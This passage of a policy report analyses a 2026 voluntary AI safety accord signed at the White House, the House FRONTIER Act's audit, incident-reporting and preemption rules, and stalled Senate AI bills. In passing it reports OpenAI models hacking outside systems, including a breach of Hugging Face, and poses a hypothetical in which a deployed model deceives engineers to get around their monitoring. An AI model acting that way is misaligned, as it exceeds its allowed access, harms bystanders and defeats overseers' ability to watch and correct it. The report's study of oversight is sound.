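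The line commits neither Trump nor the companies to support a bill. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. However, Trump asked Congress that day to write the term "Super Intelligence" into law, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### What could hold a company to its promise

The accord sets no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. Companies do not have to show the government their controls or publish their audits, and they have no deadline for hiring an auditor or forming a committee. A company is supposed to fix any serious failure an audit finds, but the accord does not require it to stop training or delay a release in the meantime.

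Trump told reporters that the document was "almost like a constitution, in a way" and that he had signed it "as president", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. His signature does not give it legal force. The accord does not instruct any agency, so it isn't an executive order, and a president cannot impose duties on companies by signing their promise. Like the 2023 commitments, it does not change state law, and it leaves the next president with nothing to revoke and nothing to enforce if a company stops complying.

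A company that broke its commitments could still face other legal action, such as a deception case by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The promise to have an outside auditor would make such a case easier to prove than most of the 2023 commitments would, because it is more specific and a company either has an auditor or does not. It is unclear whether the FTC would bring a case under Trump. When he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noted, not the FTC.

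Investors might have a better chance. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, and Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for a listing. A company that falsely told investors that independent auditors had checked its safety controls could be liable for securities fraud if the falsehood was important enough to affect their decisions.

State law could do more, by making parts of the accord enforceable against the companies it covers. If a company wrote the accord's four layers into the framework it must follow under California's SB 53, the state could fine it for ignoring them. From 2028, the Illinois audit duty will also overlap with the accord's third layer. If Congress overrode these laws without enacting duties of its own, the accord would lose its most practical means of enforcement.

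### What has happened since

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", Rugaber and colleagues reported. He also said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the agreement. Deutscher reported that Trump planned to name an "AI czar" by the end of the week.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The timing suggests this is the oversight body Trump had promised. The force is separate from the Super Intelligence Task Force that the Justice Department set up nine days later.

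Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he has experience with a system in which companies disclose information and outside auditors check it. But as director of national intelligence, he coordinates the intelligence agencies and does not have the commission's powers to regulate private companies. The accord gives the new force no right to see a company's audits, so it would have to rely on cooperation or on powers that other agencies already hold. As with the June order, Trump has put national security officials in charge rather than a civilian regulator.

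It will be hard to tell which changes the companies made because of the accord. Deutscher noted that they had already adopted several of its measures. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024. If a company now announces a committee or an auditor, it may only be renaming one it already had. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they studied the 2023 commitments, but they could at least look for the public reports that those commitments required, whereas the accord requires none.

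OpenAI's experience also raises doubts about how much the structure can do by itself. Its board committee did not prevent the Hugging Face breach. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI therefore had staff who saw the danger, as the first two layers are meant to ensure, but executives did not act on their warnings. A board committee that received such warnings directly might have intervened. The accord makes that more likely if companies follow it, but directors would still have to be willing to overrule executives who were in a hurry.

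The audits also have no settled method. Deutscher points to a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. The accord does not adopt this or any other standard, so two companies could both say they had passed an independent audit even if their auditors had checked quite different things.

### The argument over self-policing

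The White House presented the accord as proof that the industry can govern itself. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models, and spoke of "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises him on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

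House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, gave reporters a reason for not legislating yet: technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, and consensus was "elusive". Obsolescence is a fair reason to avoid putting a list of tests or a computing threshold into a statute, but a much weaker reason not to codify this accord. A duty to have internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee doesn't depend on how a particular model works, and Congress could leave the technical standards to an agency. The lack of consensus better explains why Congress has not acted, but it isn't a reason to think that voluntary rules are safer.

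Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican who cast the only Senate vote to keep the 2025 moratorium, wants the industry to write rules first and Congress to codify them later. Legislators could then see which audits found real problems before requiring them of everyone. But the accord lets companies keep audit results to themselves. Unless companies publish some results, or at least report them confidentially to Congress or an agency, legislators might learn very little from the trial period.

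In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the accord "in many ways a positive step" and saw it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Some of the signers were also cautious. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and not "the only thing we will ever do". Amodei used the same phrase, and told reporters that how to address AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion". Their position differs somewhat from Sacks's, although all of them support the accord.

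Several experts had rejected reliance on voluntary measures before the signing. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama, argued in the Brookings Institution's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that self-regulation was not enough to make AI labs take decisions in the public interest. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments were a start, but he wanted enforceable standards and independent oversight. After the signing, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, "whose costs are borne by the American people".

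Pascal's remark points to the main weakness of self-policing, which is that companies have good commercial reasons to protect their customers but weaker ones to protect everyone else. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and a bank that distrusts a model can buy another. But Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander, so it could not respond by switching to another developer. A developer that spends an extra month on security bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never pay it anything. The sums at stake make the delay expensive. Basu reported that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Commercial pressure does not determine every decision, though. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until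 it could "make confident safety decisions".

Lawsuits can make developers pay for some of the harm their models cause. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that the model's autonomy is no defense. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The risk of damages gives companies a reason to take their own controls seriously without new regulation, but courts have hardly begun to decide who is responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Lawsuits also come after the harm, so they are little help if the harm is catastrophic.

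American chemical manufacturers adopted a self-regulation program called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but at first the program had no outside verification and no real sanctions. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the program. The industry later made outside certification compulsory for members. The accord improves on the early version of Responsible Care by having an outside check from the beginning, but it also has no sanctions.

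Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators of American reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and keeps its findings confidential. A federal regulator's power to close plants gave the institute leverage. In the 1980s the institute repeatedly criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner's top executives left only after the government had closed the plant and the institute had pressed the board for changes. No federal agency has a comparable general power over frontier models.

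### Antitrust and agreements among rivals

A safety agreement among competitors can violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who prove that such an agreement injured them can recover triple damages. On September 18, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported.

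If that description is accurate, the suit faces a serious obstacle. Executives who make similar speeches have not necessarily agreed on anything, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege more than similar behavior. They must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Companies may also legally lobby the government together for rules that would restrict them all. A private agreement to delay their models would carry much more legal risk, because customers would get fewer products or get them later.

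Arguing that the delay made everyone safer would not help the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. Judges would likewise assess a pause in AI development by its effects on competition.

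The accord's four layers carry little of this risk. Each company is to set up its own controls and hire its own auditor, and the document does not limit what anyone may build or when they may release it. The regular meetings on standards need more care. Courts usually tolerate joint safety standards, but not if dominant companies use them to shut out rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that makers of steel electrical conduit were not immune from antitrust liability for packing a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a model building code. The six large developers could face a similar complaint if they wrote a standard that smaller companies or developers of open models could not meet.

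Joint work can also weaken safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls by agreeing not to compete over them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers that agreed on a common safety standard might likewise lose the incentive to exceed it.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for one. They may both be right, but about different kinds of work. Companies can already improve their own controls, publish test methods and warn one another about security flaws with little legal risk. A waiver matters far more if they want to agree on when to pause training or what kinds of model to withhold.

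A president can offer only limited protection for such an agreement. The Justice Department can say in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, and the White House can encourage companies to cooperate. But the letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and a later administration can change its mind. Trump's signature on the accord would not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices claimed that federal officials had known of and approved their program. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity and these companies had not followed that process.

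The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. News accounts of the September accord do not mention any of the required steps. If Trump took them, he could give the companies the same defense, but only because Congress delegated that power to him.

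Congress could go further by passing a new statute that exempts specified safety discussions from federal and state antitrust law, says who may attend and what records they must keep, and lets smaller developers take part. The exemption would still apply if a new president disliked the arrangement. Congress could also make much of the agreement unnecessary by imposing the requirements itself. If the law required every frontier developer to pass an outside audit before a large training run, rivals would not have to promise one another to do it.

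## The FRONTIER Act and its changing treatment of state law

Congress could require the outside audits that the September accord leaves to the companies. The House proposal that has come closest to doing so began as a June 2026 draft, which would also have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. By November, one of the two members who wrote it wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed.

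Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the June draft and the July bill together. Obernolte, a California Republican, led a House task force on AI, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, served on it. Trahan's office issued the November revision alone.

### From draft to bill

On June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on testing, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft was 269 pages long and had four titles, on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The table of contents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers topics ranging from audits of AI models to school lessons and liquid cooling.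 Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam supported the release.

The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The 74-page bill covers only the part of the draft that regulates frontier developers, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explained. The bill left out the draft's titles on workers, cybersecurity and research.

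The sponsors rewrote much of the part of the draft they kept. Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, who praised seven weeks of work with "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added". The text mostly matches his description, although the sponsors also cut some of the draft's protections.

In August, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Subramanyam pushed for new language on containing models and for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such language had become more necessary because the bill dropped the draft's requirement that each developer's safety framework address the danger of a model getting around oversight while the company used it internally, though other sections of the bill cover internal use.

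On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The release came from only one office, so it is not evidence that Obernolte or the other Republican sponsors have accepted the changes.

### Who would be covered

The draft and the bill both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in the state laws. They also define catastrophic risk much as the states do, but they sort companies differently.

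The draft copied California's dividing line. It set the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" at $500 million, and it exempted developers with $50 million or less altogether. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops that exemption and creates three tiers:

- A frontier developer is any entity that has trained such a model or started to.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
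- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

The new tiers would change which obligations apply to which companies. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework under California's law and under the draft, but not under the bill. A laboratory with only $100 million in revenue over three years and $3 billion in spending would have to publish one under the bill but not in California. The bill's test fits the industry better, since a young AI company can spend billions before its sales catch up. But a laboratory with almost no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

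### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

Both the draft and the bill would require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as the state laws do. Unlike those laws, the bill would also require a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements by regulation within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. A company could then no longer comply by following a weak plan of its own. The draft allowed the department to write such rules but did not require it to.

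The draft would have required every large developer to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, to report at least twice a year on whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The bill instead requires large developers to have an annual compliance audit by an outsider with no financial interest in them. Very large developers must also have a licensed organization judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions are adequate.

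After each assessment of a very large developer, the report goes to the government and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the auditor has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the government its response and the auditor's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

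The bill's standard for adequate precautions is looser than its procedures. It accepts precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An auditor would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. Competent auditors could disagree widely, and a developer would have reason to prefer an optimistic one. The bill tries to limit this problem by requiring conflict-of-interest rules. It also requires the government to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had warned of the weakness and the developer ignored the warning.

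Licensed auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Without some protection, most firms might refuse work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But victims of an AI disaster could not sue a safety auditor for carelessness, as investors can sue a financial auditor.

The draft required developers to report incidents within 15 days, as California does, while the bill requires reports within 72 hours, as New York does. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Both texts require a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill counts any theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident, even if nobody has yet been harmed. Unlike the draft, it does not count every failure of a model's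 safeguards.

The bill also dropped the draft's whistleblower protection, which would have let an employee punished for reporting a violation win reinstatement and double back pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the bill improved on the draft overall but objected that it gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

### CAISI, the under secretary and the Office of AI Security

The draft would have written CAISI into law, which exists only because the Commerce Department chose to set it up. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) described codifying existing programs as one of the draft's aims. In 2024, committees in both chambers had already approved bills to establish the center's predecessor, or a similar body, in statute, but neither bill passed. Obernolte sponsored the House bill.

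The draft would have given Commerce 60 days to establish the center and three more months to appoint a director. It listed 27 duties, including testing American and foreign models and licensing the auditors. It would have let the center charge fees and authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

Codifying CAISI would have made it harder to abolish, but not necessarily more open. Officials reportedly told the center this summer to stop publishing its findings. The draft doesn't require the center to publish its evaluation of any particular model, and bars it from releasing information supplied by a company without that company's consent. The provision would also have expired after three years, after which the center would again have depended on the commerce secretary's goodwill.

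The July bill gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and does not mention CAISI. The secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary, who would write the rules, license auditors, receive incident reports and order extra assessments. Because the appointment needs no Senate vote, a new administration could fill the post with its own choice in its first days, but it could not cancel the developers' duties in the same way.

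Under either text, a developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The US attorney general could sue. A state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports could also sue, but not while a federal case over the same violations was pending. The bill adds a penalty of $10,000 a day for a large developer that works on a frontier model without registering and naming its main owners.

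The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither Biden's order nor Trump's gave to officials. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones up to ten years in prison. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before a final order was issued, it could challenge the provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

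This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause addresses part of Anthropic's complaint about the export directive that took its models off the market in June. But it leaves an obvious gap, because officials could keep using export law by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign government.

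The bill offers very little between an auditor's advice and an emergency order. A very large developer must respond to recommended corrections, but the bill does not list refusing to make them as a punishable violation. Trahan's November revision would create an Office of AI Security with the power to order corrections. The office could deal with a serious weakness, such as poor protection of model weights, before it became an emergency. Officials could also overrule a company's engineers, so much depends on how the full text handles appeals and what evidence the office would need.

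### From a temporary ban to a floor

The draft's preemption clause would have barred states from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted laws of general application, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and rules on anything that happens when or after a model is deployed. The clause would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it.

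Those exceptions qualify the complaint in the headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), because they would have preserved ordinary consumer law and most of Colorado's law on automated decisions, which concerns how businesses use AI. The bill would most clearly have preempted the safety-framework requirements in the frontier laws, as would the White House's March recommendation. California's transparency report is harder to classify because it is due when a model is released.

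The draft's federal duties would have expired on the same day as the ban. The draft gave large developers a year to publish their frameworks, so that duty would have applied for only two of the three years. State laws would probably have become enforceable again afterward, much as state insolvency laws did after Congress repealed a national bankruptcy act in 1878.

The July bill replaced the draft's ban on state regulation of AI development with a narrower one. States could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. These areas are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set terms for their own purchases and apply general laws.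 The clause has no sunset, so it would last much longer than the draft's.

The bill does not define "new", which could lead to years of litigation. If the word means obligations beyond those in the federal act, the clause displaces much of existing state law, but if it means obligations that a state creates after the act passes, the clause bars only later laws. The first reading is more likely, because the clause forbids states from enforcing such requirements as well as adopting them.

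The list covers only developer disclosures, audits and incident reports, so California's whistleblower protections would probably survive. A state might even argue that it could still ban the release of models above some level of danger, a far more drastic measure than the requirements Congress would have blocked.

Trahan's revision makes the federal requirements a floor instead of a ceiling. Developers everywhere would have to meet them, and states could add stricter ones. A floor does not protect every state rule, since a company that cannot obey both federal and state law may still invoke conflict preemption. The Supreme Court held in *Geier* that a clause preserving state-law claims did not prevent conflict preemption.

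### One incident under each rule

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a very large developer establish that a model already in public use has deceived them to get around their monitoring. The deception occurred outside any test and materially raises catastrophic risk, but nobody is in imminent danger. The incident is reportable in California and New York, and would also be reportable under the July bill. The example assumes that "new" has the first meaning, that any federal reporting system is already running, and that a federal floor would keep the bill's 72-hour limit.

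| Rules in force | Who receives a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | New York's Department of Financial Services | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
| | California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 |
| Federal ceiling (July bill) | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
| Federal floor | Federal AI security office | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
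| | New York's Department of Financial Services | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
| | California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 |

Without a federal law, the developer has to report the incident to both New York and California, and New York's deadline is 12 days earlier. Illinois, which has the same deadline as New York, would require a third report. Each report has to explain what happened and why it qualifies as a reportable incident, so the second takes little extra work.

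Under the July bill's ceiling, the developer files one federal report. The two state agencies lose their right to a report, but the attorneys general of California and New York can get the federal one if they have opted in. A developer that filed ten days late could owe the federal government up to $10 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in either state. In this case the ceiling is at least as strict as either state law.

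Under a federal ceiling based on the June draft, the company would have had to report to the director of CAISI by March 16. The ceiling would also have preempted New York's 72-hour deadline if the state's law counted as regulating development. But the draft left in place state rules on what happens after deployment, and this model was already in public use, so a cautious company would still have filed in New York by March 4.

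Under the floor, a developer would formally owe three filings but might need to write only one report. If both states used their provisions for accepting federal reports, the developer would send that report to the federal government and a copy to New York.

If someone were in imminent danger, every arrangement would require the developer to report within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2.

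The larger difference between a ceiling and a floor appears when a state later tightens its rules. If California decided that 15 days was too long and cut its limit to 48 hours, a developer in the same position would have to report by 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 3. A federal floor would allow the shorter limit, but the July bill would forbid it unless California persuaded Congress to change the law.

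### The dispute over uniform rules

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, Tech Times reported. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups opposed it too, and that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Trahan had faced significant pushback over preemption before the release, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

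Charlie Bullock, whose analysis of Trump's 2025 order found most of its legal theories weak, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). On that view, the loss of state law outweighed the benefits of the draft's audits and reports.

The sponsors replied that companies need one set of rules for a product they sell nationwide. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Peters contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty states. An earlier release, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, quoted a supporter who argued that the draft still let states and parents protect children and "ensures Congress remains engaged".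 The draft's three-year sunset gave some support to the claim about Congress, but the July bill has no sunset.

The most common argument for uniformity, compliance cost, is not very strong as long as the three state laws share a template. Filing a second incident report costs a company with more than $500 million in revenue almost nothing. It could handle a dozen different forms, but it would have real trouble if two states required incompatible safeguards in the same model.

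Uniformity matters more to small companies, which cannot afford a lawyer for every state. Obernolte stressed that the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). But the state frontier laws already reserve their heaviest duties for large companies, so displacing them would save small ones little. Broader state rules, such as Colorado's, which has no size threshold, are more likely to burden a start-up, and the July bill would leave most of them in place. The bill also removed the draft's exemption for small developers, defined as those with $50 million or less in revenue.

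Defenders of state law say that states can try out rules before Congress adopts them, and the bill is good evidence for this. Its requirement to publish a safety framework matches California's, and its 72-hour deadline and duty to register and disclose owners resemble New York's. If Congress had imposed a ceiling on state rules in early 2025, those state laws would not have existed as models for the bill. However, state laws are less informative than controlled experiments because the same few companies are subject to all of them, and a developer that adopts the strictest state's precautions everywhere leaves nothing to compare them with. People in other states also live under rules that California's voters chose, which is a fair objection to leaving the matter to the states permanently.

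The most serious objection to a ceiling is that weak federal rules would block strong state ones. The July bill has larger penalties than the states' and an emergency power to stop a model, but it depends on federal officials to write the minimum standards, license the auditors and use that power. If they did little, a state could sue to enforce the existing federal rules but could not write better ones. An attorney general who wanted to protect a company could also file a weak case first, which would stop the states from suing over the same violations while it was pending.

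Timing makes this worse because the bill's preemption clause has no starting date of its own, so it would apply from enactment. Large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. Until those federal duties began, a developer could be free of the state ones. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties took effect.

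The thresholds would be a bigger problem, because the under secretary could raise the figures for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model might one day fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The under secretary could not extend the act to that model, and under the July bill a state could not impose frontier-style reporting or audits on its developer either. Under Trahan's floor, a state could set a lower threshold while Congress decided what to do.

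## Rival bills, Senate objections and the change of control in Congress

By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills besides the FRONTIER Act (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Congress has enacted none that governs frontier models. On September 29, the day Trump and the six companies signed their accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass such a bill immediately. Ted Cruz objected, and the Senate left for the midterm elections without voting on it.

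### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

Warner's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if one posed an imminent threat to national security, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

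The bill would make access compulsory, and for longer than the 30 days in Trump's voluntary June order. Its incident-reporting requirements are weaker than those in the state laws. New York sets a 72-hour limit, so a company could have to report an incident to the state almost four weeks before it had to report to the federal board.

Warner told the Senate that the September bill was "as pared down as possible". It covers fewer subjects than the Secure A.I. Development Act he had introduced in July, but would give officials more power over developers, because its board could write standards that companies had to follow. The July bill would make developers hand their model weights to the NSA at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for refusing, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. It would not let officials hold back a model or order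 repairs. The NSA director would only share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions", according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Incident reporting would also be voluntary, as Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported.

Two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, have also backed giving this job to the Commerce Department. They joined three senators from the Democratic caucus in an earlier bill for an AI safety review office there. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Sen. Hassan's office, the review office would have ensured that the most advanced models were evaluated before deployment.

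Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote unless any senator objects. The Senate passes most of its uncontroversial bills this way. For a disputed bill, the request mainly forces an opponent to object in public.

*Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner had first planned to make the request on September 24. After the request failed, he promised to keep pushing the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate did not vote, so the episode does not show how many senators support the bill. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing, but it is much easier to agree that Congress should do something than to agree on a specific board and its powers.

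Cruz said he shared the concern about safety, but he objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said a federal standard had to deal with the "patchwork of state laws". He also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

Courts can normally review an agency's binding standards after it issues them, so the demand for judges matters most if Cruz wants the government to go to court before it stops a model. That would protect developers from a mistaken order, but it could delay action by days in an emergency. The complaint about haste has some merit, because Warner's request skipped the committee stage, where senators usually hear witnesses and amend a bill. But Cruz chairs that committee, and he had canceled a session on AI legislation scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted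 to concentrate on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The disagreement over state law would be harder to settle by redrafting. Sen. Warner's office had earlier attacked the administration for again threatening to preempt state AI laws after the Senate voted 99–1 against the 2025 moratorium.

### The votes a bill needs

Without unanimous consent, a bill's supporters need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Absences do not lower that number, so opponents do not have to keep talking or even attend. Once debate ends, a simple majority can pass the bill, with the vice president breaking a tie. In the House, 218 votes are enough if all 435 members vote, but the speaker and the majority's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. If 218 members sign a petition, they can force a vote over the leaders' objections.

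Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone is present and votes. That means 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain a veto.

Preemption makes the 60 votes much harder to get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 senators oppose any new duties on developers, 35 support them only if Congress overrides state laws, and 35 support them only if state laws survive. Seventy senators want a law, but neither version gets more than 35 votes. In the real Senate, some members would accept either version. But the example shows how Warner could hear support for action from both parties while no bill had what Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) called a critical mass.

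Party leaders did not try very hard to assemble one before the election. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in mid-September that he did not see a solution reaching a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, even though warnings from the industry dominated the news. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that companies could slow down voluntarily. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

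Trump's opposition also reduces the incentive to compromise. Senators take a political risk when they vote for a bill that angers their own side, and they gain little if the president vetoes it. On September 14 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also said the government's existing powers were sufficient. 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting, describes this as a hint that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

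The president's later remarks leave some doubt about whether he would sign a bill. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He might accept a modest bill, especially one that preempted state laws, as he has asked Congress to do. He would probably veto a bill that created a licensing system or a board with wide powers.

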